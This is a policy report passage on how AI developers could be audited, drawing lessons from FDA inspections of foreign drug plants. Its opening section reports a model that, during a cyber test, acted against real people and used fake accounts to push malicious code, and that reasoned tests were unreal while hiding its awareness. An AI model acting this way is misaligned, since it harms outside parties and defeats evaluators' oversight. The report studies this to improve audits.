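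A model can also behave worse because it thinks the situation is unreal. In a UK AISI exercise, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute had deliberately left internet access on and that the safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

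UK AISI's researchers then repeated the exercise in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sound advice because otherwise a developer could explain away failures by pointing to the model's doubts about whether the test was real.

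A pass is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from test awareness. Test awareness alone doesn't mean that a model misbehaves in use, and OpenAI's results point the other way. But the more easily a model can recognise a test and guess its purpose, the less a good result shows about ordinary use.

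Auditors can't solve this just by reading what the model writes while it works. In its June 2026 system card, a published report on a new model's tests, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 did not always put its awareness into words. Models can also do more reasoning than before without writing it down. Without any written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models were limited to problems that would take about six.

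More realistic tests are a better answer. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper from June 2026, takes recent conversations with real users, removes identifying details, and has the unreleased model continue the conversations. The model has few clues that it is being tested. An outside auditor would need the developer's private records to do the same, and users might object to a foreign government reading them. Published conversations are easier to get, but OpenAI warns that older ones may not bring out the same failures, because people now use AI differently.

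### Who sets the date and the terms today

Developers who let outsiders see private information usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues write that the companies can substantially influence when testing happens, what it covers and what the testers publish. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had the model for about four weeks before release, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report. The voluntary American scheme sets a similar limit of 30 days. A month is enough to run existing tests but leaves little time to investigate a surprising result.

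Outside testers have better access than customers in some respects. UK AISI received Mythos 5 without its safeguards against hacking, so it could measure what the model was able to do. It also tests models after release and works with developers on fixes, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The system card for Mythos 5.2 has separate sections on the work of METR and UK AISI, as the contents of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) show. But even a thorough test of a model does not show who answers the alerts at the company or what other models the company has trained. In one report, UK AISI lists models' awareness of being tested and the limited number of scenarios among the limits of its testing.

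These arrangements have an effect. In September 2026 Anthropic rated the alignment risk from its new models as low rather than very low, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in cyber evaluations. A company that wanted only a clean report would not have done that. But the decision was Anthropic's, and a less careful developer could have kept the old rating or ended the testing.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits, based on how much the auditor must take on trust. The best current practice reaches only the first. They recommend the second, in which the auditor sees more private information and relies less on the company's statements, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. So even a good audit today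 cannot rule out that the developer staged what the auditor saw.

### Continuous and random access

The FDA's findings about a plant may stand for years, because production lines change slowly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose attaching conditions to each finding, so that it lapses automatically when those conditions no longer hold. They also propose that auditors periodically review what changes slowly, such as management, return after a new release or a serious incident, and use software to monitor what changes quickly, such as the behaviour of the AI service offered to the public.

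Remote checks also cost less than visits. Suppose a developer switches off its monitoring on 10% of days to save computing power. A single surprise visit has a 10% chance of falling on such a day. With n checks on random days, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.9^n

Twelve checks a year give a 72% chance of detection, and one a week gives more than 99%. More frequent checks raise q in the deterrence condition without requiring a flight, a visa or a second inspector, so the regulator avoids the trade-off that made surprise visits to drug plants expensive.

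The weakness of a permanent connection is that the company knows exactly what the auditor can see. It could keep the connected systems in order and do its risky work elsewhere. The computing totals would help expose this, as would letting the auditor choose at random which records to open. Without that random choice, continuous access gives the company nearly as much warning as an inspection announced long in advance.

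Developers have two serious objections. One is security, since every connection opened for auditors gives thieves another way in, and testers also make mistakes. After the Mythos 5 incident, UK AISI had to pause its own highest-risk cyber tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened its controls on internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. It resumed most testing about two months after reporting the incident. The episode is a good reason to keep dangerous tests on well-guarded machines, but a much weaker reason to stop auditors from seeing staffing records or access logs, which they can read without touching the weights.

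The other objection is that training records contain methods a competitor would pay for. Anthropic removes some passages from its published risk report because they are commercially sensitive or could help someone misuse a model, and shows the full text to an internal review team. That protects the secrets, but the reviewers work for the company. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and the specialists they pay to break into their systems. A few auditors could read the most sensitive files on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, and AI could summarise material too sensitive to share. Reading the files on site seems safer, because an auditor who sees only a summary has to trust whoever set up the summariser. But it would be harder to make this work abroad, where a developer may doubt that it could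 sue a foreign government's auditor for a leak.

Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret. If they run a test on the developer's computers, the developer may be able to read the questions and train its next model on them. Auditors can hold some questions back and replace the rest regularly, or run the test on a machine that neither side can open alone, though this takes more preparation than a surprise visit.

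Surprise visits remain useful for checking what isn't done on a computer. An auditor who arrives unannounced at night can see whether anyone is answering the alerts, and can speak to engineers before a manager coaches them. Surprise visits to a foreign developer would be much easier for an auditor who already lived in the country, as the FDA's staff in China do.

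## Inspector numbers, skills and languages

According to GAO, seven of the nine drug inspector posts in the FDA's China office were vacant in June 2024, as were four of the seven posts in India. That left five inspectors based in the two countries, which together had 1,079 plants. Staff who travel from the United States do most foreign inspections, and the FDA is short of them too. Its drug inspections fell 36%, from 1,671 in fiscal 2019 to 1,065 in fiscal 2023, and its officials attributed the drop partly to a lack of inspectors.

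### Why inspectors leave

New inspectors start in a general pool in the United States and at first inspect only American plants. With experience, they can inspect plants abroad, join a group that specialises in foreign inspections, or move to an overseas office. The table gives GAO's figures for each group.

| Group | Posts, June 2024 | Vacant, November 2021 | Vacant, June 2024 | Share of foreign inspections, 2019 |
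|---|---|---|---|---|
| General pool | about 230 | 20 | 37 | 72% |
| Foreign specialists | 21 | 10 | 3 | 18% |
| India and China offices | 16 | 5 | 11 | 11% |

GAO puts total vacancies at 25 in November 2021 and 51 in June 2024, but its 2021 figures for the three groups add up to 35. The total of 25 seems to exclude the specialists, so vacancies probably rose from 35 to 51. They were higher still in 2023, at 73, according to RAPS.

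The FDA has more trouble keeping inspectors in the job than recruiting them. Between October 2021 and June 2024 it hired 105 inspectors into the general pool and lost 105. Of those it lost, 61% took other jobs at the FDA, 29% left the agency and 10% retired.

Turnover in the pool was 22% in both fiscal 2022 and 2023, and a new inspector typically needs two to three years of experience before working alone abroad. If everyone in the pool has the same 22% chance of leaving each year, the share of recruits still there after two and a half years is

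0.78^2.5 ≈ 54%

The FDA has to hire almost two people to get one who can inspect a foreign plant alone. In June 2024, 36% of the inspector pool could not yet work alone at foreign plants. Senior inspectors also complete fewer inspections because they spend time training these colleagues.

Officials say travel is the biggest reason inspectors leave. Inspectors spend between 25% and 75% of their time travelling, often alone. One left home on a Thursday and travelled for 41 hours to start work in China on the Monday. Another told GAO of being assaulted on a foreign trip. On a three-week trip, the report on the first plant can be due before the inspector gets home. Using European regulators' reports has made the travel harder, because it removed many of the trips to Europe, so a larger share of the remaining trips are to India and China.

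Pay explains only some of the departures. Among inspectors who moved to other FDA centres, at least 29% got a raise, averaging 30%, but at least 42% moved for the same salary. The FDA has begun to put inspectors on a more generous pay scale, but in GAO's examples it raises the maximum salary for each grade by only 2% to 7%. That won't keep someone who has been offered 30% more or who is tired of travelling.

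The FDA has no full plan for reducing inspectors' travel and workload, because the obvious remedies would immediately reduce the number of inspections. Managers discussed temporarily moving inspectors to jobs without travel, or sending them abroad for fewer weeks each year, but either change would make the agency miss its inspection goals. Hiring more inspectors would eventually lighten the load, but senior inspectors would have to train them instead of inspecting. GAO responded that inspectors' departures are already reducing the number of inspections, and recommended that the FDA make a plan. In March 2026, the FDA replied that it was hiring and looking for ways to reduce the burden on each inspector. GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

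A hypothetical example shows how GAO could be right. Suppose an inspector who has qualified for foreign work makes five trips a year and leaves after two years, for a total of ten trips. If a limit of four trips a year led the inspector to stay for four years, the total would be 16. But foreign inspections would fall by a fifth in the first year, and a manager with an annual target would have to explain the drop long before the benefit arrived.

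In April 2025 the Trump administration laid off about 3,500 FDA employees. It spared the inspectors but not the staff who arranged their travel, budgets and translators. A veteran inspector told Malis, Dailey and colleagues (2025, *Safety of Foreign-Made Medications in Question After FDA Layoffs*) that nearly 70 of these staff had lost their jobs and that about a third had come back. The health department said that the cuts had not affected inspections. But inspectors now arrange most of their own flights and lodging (Perrone, 2026, *Cyclospora outbreak followed years of declining FDA foreign inspections*), which leaves them less time to inspect plants.

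By March 2026 the FDA had just over 200 inspectors for human and animal drugs and expected to add 45 or more over the next year or so, according to Eglovitch. At 22% turnover, about 44 of the 200 would leave in a year, so 45 recruits would do little more than replace them. Two inspectors told Malis and colleagues that the job needs another 100 to 200 experienced people. The agency as a whole had more than 1,000 open jobs in November, according to Bilodeau's *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (2026). More money alone may not solve the problem. GAO's *FDA* (2026) reports that the agency's funding grew between 2008 and 2024, largely from industry fees, but staffing problems still limited its inspections.

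### The average interval between visits

Dividing the number of plants in a country by the number of inspections there in a year gives the average interval between visits. The table uses GAO's plant counts for January 2024 and its inspection counts for fiscal 2023.

| Place | Average interval in years |
|---|---|
| Switzerland | 2.1 |
| India | 2.8 |
| Canada | 3.9 |
| Japan | 3.9 |
| All foreign countries | 4.4 |
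| United States | 4.5 |
| China | 5.4 |
| Germany | 9.8 |

For decades the FDA visited foreign plants less often than American ones, but in fiscal 2023 the average wait for a visit was almost the same for both. On average, Indian plants had a much shorter wait than American plants, and Chinese plants waited about a year longer than American plants.

These figures are rough. The FDA chooses plants by risk, and the counts include preapproval and for-cause inspections, so a troubled plant may get three visits while one with few known problems waits ten years. The counts also leave out almost 200 European inspection reports that the FDA used in place of its own visits in 2023. Adding 200 would shorten the average foreign interval to about 3.4 years, and such reports help explain Germany's long interval. The FDA resumed routine inspections later in China than elsewhere.

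The balance between foreign and domestic inspections may also have shifted since. In fiscal 2025 the FDA made 546 surveillance and for-cause inspections abroad, or about one for every 4.7 foreign plants. In the United States it made one for every 4.8 plants if medical gas sites are included, but possibly as many as one for every 2.4 if they are not.

In the deterrence condition, the chance of an inspection in a given year, q, is about one divided by the number of years between inspections, or 0.36 in India and 0.18 in China. The hypothetical plant saves $2 million a year by cheating and loses $20 million if caught. If inspectors find violations 60% of the time, its expected yearly loss from cheating is about $4.3 million in India and $2.2 million in China, so it would comply in both countries. If advance notice halves the chance of detection, the expected loss falls to $2.1 million in India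 and $1.1 million in China, so the plant would only just comply in India and would cheat in China.

### Interpreters who work for the plant

Inspectors who don't speak the local language have generally relied on translators supplied by the plant. Inspectors told GAO that this raises doubts about the accuracy of what they hear. An interpreter loyal to the plant can turn "we never test it" into "we don't test every batch" without the inspector knowing. Workers may also be less frank about a supervisor when a colleague is translating.

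The FDA has designed a trial to find out how much the choice of interpreter matters. At plants in mainland China, some inspectors would bring interpreters from the US State Department and others would use the plant's. The trial would cover 34 to 119 inspections, depending on how precise a result the agency wants. It would compare how thorough and timely the inspections are, and what each kind of interpreter costs.

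The trial has not started. The FDA finished designing it in April 2023 but prioritized its pilot of unannounced inspections. In July 2025 the agency told GAO that it could not start the trial until it received the necessary resources. GAO had raised the problem in testimony to Congress in 2019.

The delay matters more as surprise visits become common. A plant with 12 weeks' notice can hire a professional interpreter, but a plant with 30 minutes' notice may offer whichever manager speaks the best English, and that manager may have the most to hide. Translation software could help inspectors read written records and, if they were allowed to record conversations, catch errors in the spoken translation. But inspectors who already worry about China's security laws may be reluctant to put a plant's documents into an American computer system.

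### Slow returns to plants that failed

Staff shortages also affect what happens after an inspection. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Food and Drug Administration’s Foreign For-Cause Drug Inspection Program* (2022) covers all 64 foreign for-cause drug inspections in a 15-month period before the FDA reorganised its inspectorate in 2017, and all 68 in another 15-month period after.

The FDA cut the average time it took to classify an inspection from 185 days to 99, though it still missed its 90-day target 40% of the time. When a plant had failed but was not under an import alert, inspectors returned an average of 460 days after the agency had settled the rating and taken any further action, up from 329 days before the reorganisation. The later average covers only six plants and the earlier one 11, so the increase may be due to chance. On either average, a plant with serious known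 problems could keep supplying Americans for about a year or more before anyone checked its repairs.

The inspector general also looked at the training of the 65 people who led these inspections. Two had led an inspection before completing the required training, and the FDA could not produce full training records for six others. The agency said that all of them were qualified and that it had misplaced some records during office moves.

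### Getting more from the same staff

The FDA copes with scarce staff mainly by sending inspectors where the risk is greatest. Suppose it did 1,065 inspections a year, as in fiscal 2023, and judged a fifth of its 4,743 plants to be high-risk. Visiting those every two years would take about 474 inspections a year. The remaining 591 would cover the other plants once every 6.4 years. This approach is sensible if the risk ratings are right. But the ratings depend partly on past inspections, so the FDA knows least about the plants it visits least. Inspecting a few low-risk plants at random would help it find mistakes in its ratings.

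In April 2026 the FDA began a pilot of one-day assessments at lower-risk sites. By the end of the month it had carried out about 46, covering foods, medical products and clinical research as well as drugs. Most ended with no action indicated, and inspectors stayed longer at some sites where they found significant problems, according to the FDA (2026). The agency uses AI to help choose the sites, but it has not published which tools it uses or how it separates lower-risk sites from higher-risk ones, as Richardson and Snow (2026) point out in *One Day at a Time*.

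A full drug inspection covers at least four of a plant's six main systems, such as its laboratory and its production line, and an abbreviated one covers at least two. The FDA has set no such minimum for the one-day visits. Former officials told Perrone that short visits are not equivalent to traditional inspections, which can take a week or more to document serious problems. The good results so far are weak evidence, because the FDA picked sites it expected to pass. The agency could learn what the short visits miss by sending full teams to a random sample of sites that had just passed one. Short visits also save less labour abroad than at home, since the inspector still has to fly there.

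The FDA did nearly 600 remote record reviews in fiscal 2021 as a partial substitute for inspections. Officials told GAO that a review takes about as long as an inspection, apart from the travel. Mostly the same inspectors do both. Some plants sent far more documents than needed because they couldn't tell what the agency wanted. All ten inspectors GAO interviewed preferred to inspect in person, except in limited circumstances.

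Records requests are more useful when the FDA has a narrow question for many companies. After contaminated syrups and other liquid medicines were linked to more than 300 deaths abroad, mostly of young children, the FDA sent about 170 requests to find out whether manufacturers were testing for the poison. Inspecting 170 plants instead would have taken up about a sixth of its inspections for fiscal 2023.

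A plant must by law answer a records request, but a video tour or live conversation is voluntary. A telephone call would often clear up confusion about the records, but inspectors hesitate to suggest one because it would make the compulsory review voluntary. The FDA made only nine live remote evaluations between fiscal 2021 and 2023, all for companies that wanted a product approved. The agency asked Congress for compulsory powers in three successive budget requests. In a video tour, plant staff hold the camera, so the inspector sees only what they choose to show.

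Reports from trusted regulators save the most labour, because another agency's staff do the whole inspection, but they mostly cover plants in Europe. In fiscal 2021, the FDA used about 30 European reports on plants outside Europe, in countries such as India and China, and in 2023 it used fewer than five.

### How many people an AI auditor needs

A public body that audited AI developers would travel much less than the FDA, which made 621 foreign drug inspections in fiscal 2023. If there were six leading developers, all abroad, and auditors visited each one every month, they would make 72 trips a year. The body's difficulty would be finding people who understand the models well enough to test them, since the developers want to hire the same people.

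*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) estimates how many staff such a body would need by comparing nine existing auditing systems. Eight are American, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, and the ninth covers large online platforms in the European Union. The paper scores each industry on how much harm it could do to outsiders, how uncertain the risks are, how sensitive the information is and how much it costs to check a company's claims. Governments did more of the auditing themselves where these scores were high and a few companies dominated the market.

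The researchers then counted the public audit staff in seven of the American systems and scaled the numbers to the American market for generative AI, which they put at $25 billion in 2024.

| System | Public audit staff | Staff scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
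| Securities, telecoms devices and accounting | 30 or fewer in each | under 30 in each |

They estimated, as a first, rough approximation, that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU could need hundreds of auditors if the risks of AI stay high and the market stays concentrated. The weakest part of the estimate, as they partly acknowledge, is the assumption that the need for auditors rises with an industry's revenue. If AI sales double, the estimate doubles too, even if the same six companies are selling the same number of models. The comparison also describes how governments staff their audits today, without measuring whether those audits work. The FDA's record is a reason for caution, since an agency can have the usual number of inspectors and still have too few.

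Counting the work directly gives another estimate. Stein and colleagues expect that testing a model for a single threat, such as help with cyberattacks, could take up to a dozen people. Suppose that six developers each release three major models a year and that auditors test each model for four threats. That makes 72 tests. If each occupies 12 people for a month, the body needs

72 × 12 ÷ 12 = 72 full-time staff

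If each test takes three months, it needs 216. Neither figure includes the people who would design new tests, check security or read the developers' records. "Hundreds" therefore looks reasonable for thorough audits. A body with a few dozen testers would have to leave out some models and threats.

Governments could share the work with private firms. Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies, or experts they appoint, run the tests that need access to a model's internals or involve dangerous information. Private auditors could check management and security and run simpler tests, under public supervision. This would reduce the government's workload, but an auditor the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Baxter's auditors took a far more favourable view of the heparin plant than the FDA did five months later. If the government chose the private auditors, they would have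 less reason to please the developer.

The study covers audits within a single country, so it doesn't address language barriers. An audit of a Chinese developer would involve internal messages, test reports and interviews in Chinese. An ordinary interpreter might not understand a discussion of training data, and one supplied by the developer would raise the same doubts as one supplied by a drug plant. The auditing body would need a few technical staff fluent in Chinese, and they would probably need security clearances.

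### Public budgets and industry pay

The existing public bodies started at very different sizes. In 2023 the British government gave an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became UK AISI. For fiscal 2024 the US Congress allotted up to $10 million to the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May 2024 the European Commission said that its AI Office would employ more than 140 people, including technical specialists, lawyers, economists and administrators. These figures date from the bodies' founding and are a poor guide to their present strength. The AI Office's planned staff was at the low end of what Stein and colleagues recommend, and many of those people would not audit models.

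Pay is a bigger obstacle to staffing AI audits than drug inspections. The FDA's new pay scale for its most senior inspectors went up to $191,900 in 2024. By 2025 leading AI developers were advertising research jobs at more than $300,000 a year, not counting shares. Most inspectors who leave the FDA's general pool stay in the agency, where colleagues can still call on their experience. An AI auditor who leaves for a developer takes their experience and their knowledge of the auditing body's tests to a company that the body audits.

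A government can't match those salaries for hundreds of people, but it may not have to. At least 42% of the inspectors who moved to other FDA centres did so without a raise, which suggests that working conditions matter too. AI auditors can do most of their work without leaving home, and a public institute can offer them models from several competing companies to study. Stein and colleagues also suggest keeping a pool of accredited outside experts whom the government can call on when many new models arrive at once. Those experts would have to disclose any work for the companies they audit.

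### AI tools as a substitute for auditors

AI could do some of this work. Models already run tests and score the transcripts, as in Anthropic's automated audit of its own models, and they can search far more records than a person could read. How much labour this saves depends heavily on the number of false alarms. Suppose a tool reads a million log entries and wrongly flags 2% of them. Checking those 20,000 false alarms at five minutes each would take a person about 1,670 hours, close to a year's work. With a rate of 0.1%, it would take about 83 hours.

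An auditor also has to know what the tool misses. The auditor can test this by planting known faults in a set of records, such as a backdated approval or a deleted test result, and counting how many the tool finds. These examples should be kept secret, because a developer that knew them could learn what kinds of fault the tool overlooks.

The best AI tools for an audit may come from the companies under audit. A developer's model might share the weaknesses of the model it is checking, or be biased in its maker's favor when reviewing records, and the auditor would struggle to detect either fault. Using models from two competing developers, or an open-weight model on the auditor's own computers, would reduce this risk. People would still have to interview staff, decide which risks to test for and defend the findings if the developer challenged them in court. AI tools can therefore reduce the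 number of auditors needed to read logs and run routine tests, but they do much less to reduce the need for experienced auditors.

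## Import alerts and the exemptions from them

An import alert is the heaviest penalty a foreign drug plant faces after a bad inspection. Since 2013 the FDA has repeatedly exempted drugs from these alerts when it feared Americans could not get them elsewhere.

### From a bad inspection to a detained shipment

The FDA has many import alerts, each for a particular kind of violation. A plant that refuses inspection goes on one of them, and a plant that breaches GMP goes on number 66-40. FDA's *Import Alert 66-40* (2026) explains the procedure:

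1. The FDA learns that a plant is breaching GMP. The evidence can come from its own inspection, a remote review of records or a partner regulator's inspection.
2. The agency's drug centre weighs the evidence and decides whether to put the plant on the alert's "red list". An entry can cover everything the plant makes or only certain products.
3. Border staff may then detain the plant's shipments without examining them.
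4. The importer can submit documents to show that the plant has corrected the violation, and the drug centre decides whether to release that shipment.
5. The plant stays on the list until the FDA is confident that its future shipments will comply.

Border staff normally need a reason to stop a shipment, but once a plant is on the red list, the importer must give them a reason to let its shipments through. A clean laboratory test is unlikely to be enough, because the charge is about how the factory operates.

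To get off the list, a firm petitions the FDA. The FDA's *Removal from DWPE Under Import Alert* (DWPE stands for detention without physical examination), which covers all kinds of goods, advises firms to explain how the problem arose, how they fixed it and how they will prevent a recurrence. It also recommends offering evidence, such as five clean shipments or an outside audit. Drug plants often face another inspection as well, because the FDA generally reinspects a plant that has received a warning letter before removing it from the list. A plant that has finished its repairs may therefore have to wait for an inspector.

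A warning letter alone is much milder than an import alert. It may hold up approval of new drugs, but the plant can keep shipping those it already sells. In an article on the Indian company Ipca, RAPS counted at least 13 other Indian manufacturers that had received warning letters citing unreliable data since May 2013. The FDA had not put all of them on import alert.

### How many plants are listed, and for how long

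Redica Systems, a company that collects FDA documents, counted 41 Indian sites on the red list in mid-2024, according to the drug supplier Actiza Pharma. That is about 7% of the 592 Indian plants that GAO counted in January 2024. Redica's count is second-hand here and should be taken as approximate.

The number of new listings is the best guide for China. The FDA added 75 in fiscal 2024, of which 39% (about 29 sites) were in China and 13% (about 10) were in India, according to GMP Publishing. RAPS (2025) reported that the agency issued 126 import alerts in fiscal 2025, which an FDA official called a significant increase.

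These numbers seem inconsistent with the inspection results. In fiscal 2025, 17.9% of inspections in India ended in OAI, compared with 8% in China, according to the FDA. That is about 37 inspections in India and 13 in China. The likely explanation is that 65% of the new listings in fiscal 2024 were makers of over-the-counter products. The FDA can list such a company without inspecting it, after reading its records or failing to get them.

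Some listings last more than a decade. The list published in June 2026 still included an Australian firm from 2009, a Belgian one from 2011 and a Canadian one from 2012. But a company that has given up on the American market has no reason to petition for removal, so old entries don't show how long repairs take. Plants of the Indian company Wockhardt, which the FDA banned in 2013, were still under import alert in August 2025, according to ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom. A month earlier, Wockhardt had announced that it would stop making generic drugs for the United States.

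### The exemptions ProPublica found

In June 2025 ProPublica reported that the FDA had allowed more than 20 banned factories to keep sending certain products to the United States. Nearly all the factories were in India, with one in China and one in Hungary. Since 2013 the exemptions had covered more than 150 drugs or ingredients, including antibiotics, chemotherapy and epilepsy medicines.

The FDA told the reporters that it kept no comprehensive list of exemptions, so they built one. The agency's website shows only the current version of each import alert, but the reporters found hundreds of older versions, going back more than 15 years, in Redica's collection and the Internet Archive. The exemptions appeared as brief notes scattered through long lists of firms. ProPublica extracted them once with a program that searched for keywords and patterns, and separately with AI. Reporters then compared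 the two sets of results and verified each entry.

The exemptions almost certainly existed, because the entries come from the FDA's own lists. The reporters' total is higher than the number of different medicines, because they counted a drug once for every factory that had an exemption for it and counted tablets and injections of the same drug separately. But they may also have missed some exemptions. The lists don't show how much of each drug reached patients. Intas Pharmaceuticals, the company with the most exemptions, said it never shipped some of its exempted drugs because the FDA had found other suppliers.

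In 2022, inspectors at a plant owned by Intas found that workers had torn up testing records and poured acid on some that were in a rubbish bag. At another Intas plant, inspectors reported that staff "routinely manipulated" records to hide particles in the company's drugs. The FDA banned imports from both plants in 2023 but granted more than 50 exemptions at the same time. Two years later, 24 of the exemptions were still in force.

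By August 2025 the FDA had lifted its plant bans for seven of the 17 companies on ProPublica's list. The other ten still had banned plants, and four of those companies (Intas, Shilpa Medicare, Sun Pharma and Viatris) still had exemptions.

### Sun Pharma's plant at Halol

The longest record concerns Sun Pharma's plant at Halol, in western India. Halol was the company's flagship plant for the United States, where Sun sells nearly $2 billion worth of medicines a year. ProPublica obtained years of letters between the company and the FDA.

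In September 2014, three inspectors found a ceiling leaking into buckets in a sterile area of Sun's Halol plant. The plant had no procedures to prevent contamination of its injectable drugs. Sun hired consultants and by February 2015 reported more than 120 fixes. The FDA still sent a warning letter in December 2015, calling the plant's drugs adulterated. Sun's managers flew to FDA headquarters the next month to describe their progress, and the company pledged to spend $218 million on improvements.

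Inspectors found more problems in 2016. That year Sun also discovered that some of its carbidopa-levodopa tablets, which treat Parkinson's disease, did not dissolve properly, and it soon recalled 8,500 bottles. Inspectors found further violations on two visits in 2018. On a third visit, that December, they noted that Sun, which was seeking approval for three new injectable drugs, had corrected earlier faults. A month later Sun recalled 135,000 vials of vecuronium, a muscle relaxant used in surgery, because of glass particles.

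The FDA inspected Halol twice more in 2019. It found new problems with the injectable drugs and discovered that employees could edit microbiological test results without oversight. The FDA classified the December inspection as Official Action Indicated (OAI), which suspended approval of any more drugs from the plant, according to Citeline's *Halol Plant Approvals Still On Hold*. Yet the FDA's drug shortage staff contacted Sun after that inspection to make sure it would continue to produce doxorubicin, a cancer drug. The FDA left the team that oversaw Halol's inspections out of important discussions with the company.

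The pandemic delayed the next inspection until 26 April 2022, when three inspectors arrived unannounced. Over two weeks they found what looked like metal shavings on equipment and water leaking near areas where the plant made sterile drugs. Records showed that the plant had shipped vials with "blackish" contamination to the United States. It had also received 811 complaints since January 2020 about crystals in an injectable drug, which ProPublica identifies as testosterone. Crystals are common in testosterone and normally dissolve when a patient warms the vial. Sun had judged the product acceptable but could not produce data showing that the crystals dissolved.

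On 7 December 2022 the FDA wrote to Sun's managing director that the company's Halol plant was on import alert. The letter exempted 14 "medically necessary drugs for which there are shortage implications". Eight days later the FDA sent a warning letter about the plant's sterile production, according to RAPS.

The FDA evidently exempted the 14 drugs because patients needed them, not because Halol made them well. They included vecuronium and the Parkinson's tablets, both of which Sun had recalled. Four of the 14 were injections, although the inspectors had found leaks near the sterile areas. Testosterone was not exempt, so the ban did stop one of the products with the most complaints.

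Inspectors returned for a surprise visit in June 2025 and found that the plant had failed to investigate bacteria in test vials, disinfect manufacturing areas properly or handle sterile vials and stoppers correctly. Singh reported in *Sun Pharma's Halol plant gets OAI classification from US FDA inspection* that the FDA again gave the plant an OAI classification and kept it under import alert. Five drugs were still exempt from the alert at the time of the visit, and three of them were injections (vecuronium, doxorubicin and the prostate cancer treatment leuprolide).

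The FDA imposed a ban eight years after the first of these inspections, and two and a half years later the plant still did not comply. Sun says it has upgraded Halol, works with consultants and tests its drugs to verify that they are safe. Its large spending pledge suggests that saving money was not the only cause of the problems. A senior FDA employee told ProPublica that the company might be hiding problems or might not know how to fix them. If it didn't know how, a heavier penalty would have done little to improve the plant, though it would have kept more of the plant's drugs from patients.

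### The FDA's defence of the exemptions

The FDA argues that it granted exemptions to prevent shortages, which also harm patients. By 2010 more than 200 critical medicines were scarce in the United States, including cancer drugs and the emergency drugs on hospital crash carts. Low profits had left few companies making them, and the FDA's enforcement abroad had temporarily closed some production lines. Congress criticised the agency and began to require yearly reports on what it was doing about shortages. Woodcock, who ran the drug centre for most of this period, told ProPublica that without exemptions the FDA might have had to buy from a "totally unknown manufacturer, say, from China or somewhere."

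The agency also set conditions, asking in the Halol letter for an independent reviewer to certify every batch of an exempted drug before it went to the United States. The reviewer was to examine the manufacturing records and test results, and the plant was to test each batch three times. For each injectable drug, Sun had to make three trial runs with a nutrient broth in place of the medicine, since any microbes that got in would grow in the broth. A former FDA official told the reporters that these checks made the chance of a bad drug "tiny", since the plant was "getting tested more often".

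More testing probably catches some bad batches, but these checks depend heavily on the company. The FDA told ProPublica that they were mandatory, but in its letter to Sun it only "recommended" them. The reviewer relies partly on the plant's own records, and the FDA had banned some of these plants because it could not trust their records. Nor can a reviewer evaluate test records that somebody has destroyed with acid. Neither the FDA nor Intas would name the consultants, so outsiders could not judge their independence.

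The FDA could have tested the drugs itself but did not do so routinely. It said it tested according to risk and declined to give the reporters any results. Woodcock cited the expense and conceded that regular testing "would have enhanced our confidence". The European Union, by contrast, requires quality checks within its borders for medicines made in India and China.

The secrecy is harder to defend than the exemptions. The FDA did not mention them in its yearly shortage reports to Congress until 2024, and then only in a footnote. Woodcock said she had occasionally told congressional staff about them in closed meetings. Margaret Hamburg, who led the FDA from 2009 to 2015, knew of the practice but said its extent surprised her. Two senior employees who worked on shortages had never heard of it.

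Woodcock feared that publicity would cause "some kind of frenzy". Her fear had some basis, because a patient who stops taking an epilepsy drug in alarm may be harmed more than one who takes a doubtful tablet. But the FDA could have told hospitals and wholesalers which drugs came from banned plants without frightening patients. A hospital pharmacist could then have paid more for another company's version or watched for unusual reactions.

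### What the complaints cannot show

ProPublica searched the FDA's adverse event database, which collects reports of health problems that patients, doctors and companies connect with a drug. It found more than 8,000 reports about the exempted drugs, from before and after the bans. After the exemptions, more than 600 reports concerned drugs from Halol and the two Intas plants, and those reports mentioned about 70 hospitalisations and nine deaths. One patient described an antidepressant from Intas that smelled of rotten eggs.

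These reports cannot establish whether the exempted drugs killed or injured anyone. The FDA does not verify the reports, and a patient with cancer may die for reasons unrelated to a drug's quality. Some problems may be side effects of a properly made drug, and the FDA received similar complaints about other manufacturers' versions. The reporters counted only cases with a single main suspect drug, which reduces the confusion but does not prove that the drug was the cause.

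The number of reports also depends on how many people take the drug. Suppose one company's epilepsy tablet draws 200 reports from a million patients and another's draws 20 from 100,000. Both have the same rate, 2 in 10,000. ProPublica's totals aren't adjusted for the number of patients. Even if they were, publicity about a ban could raise the rate by leading more people to file reports.

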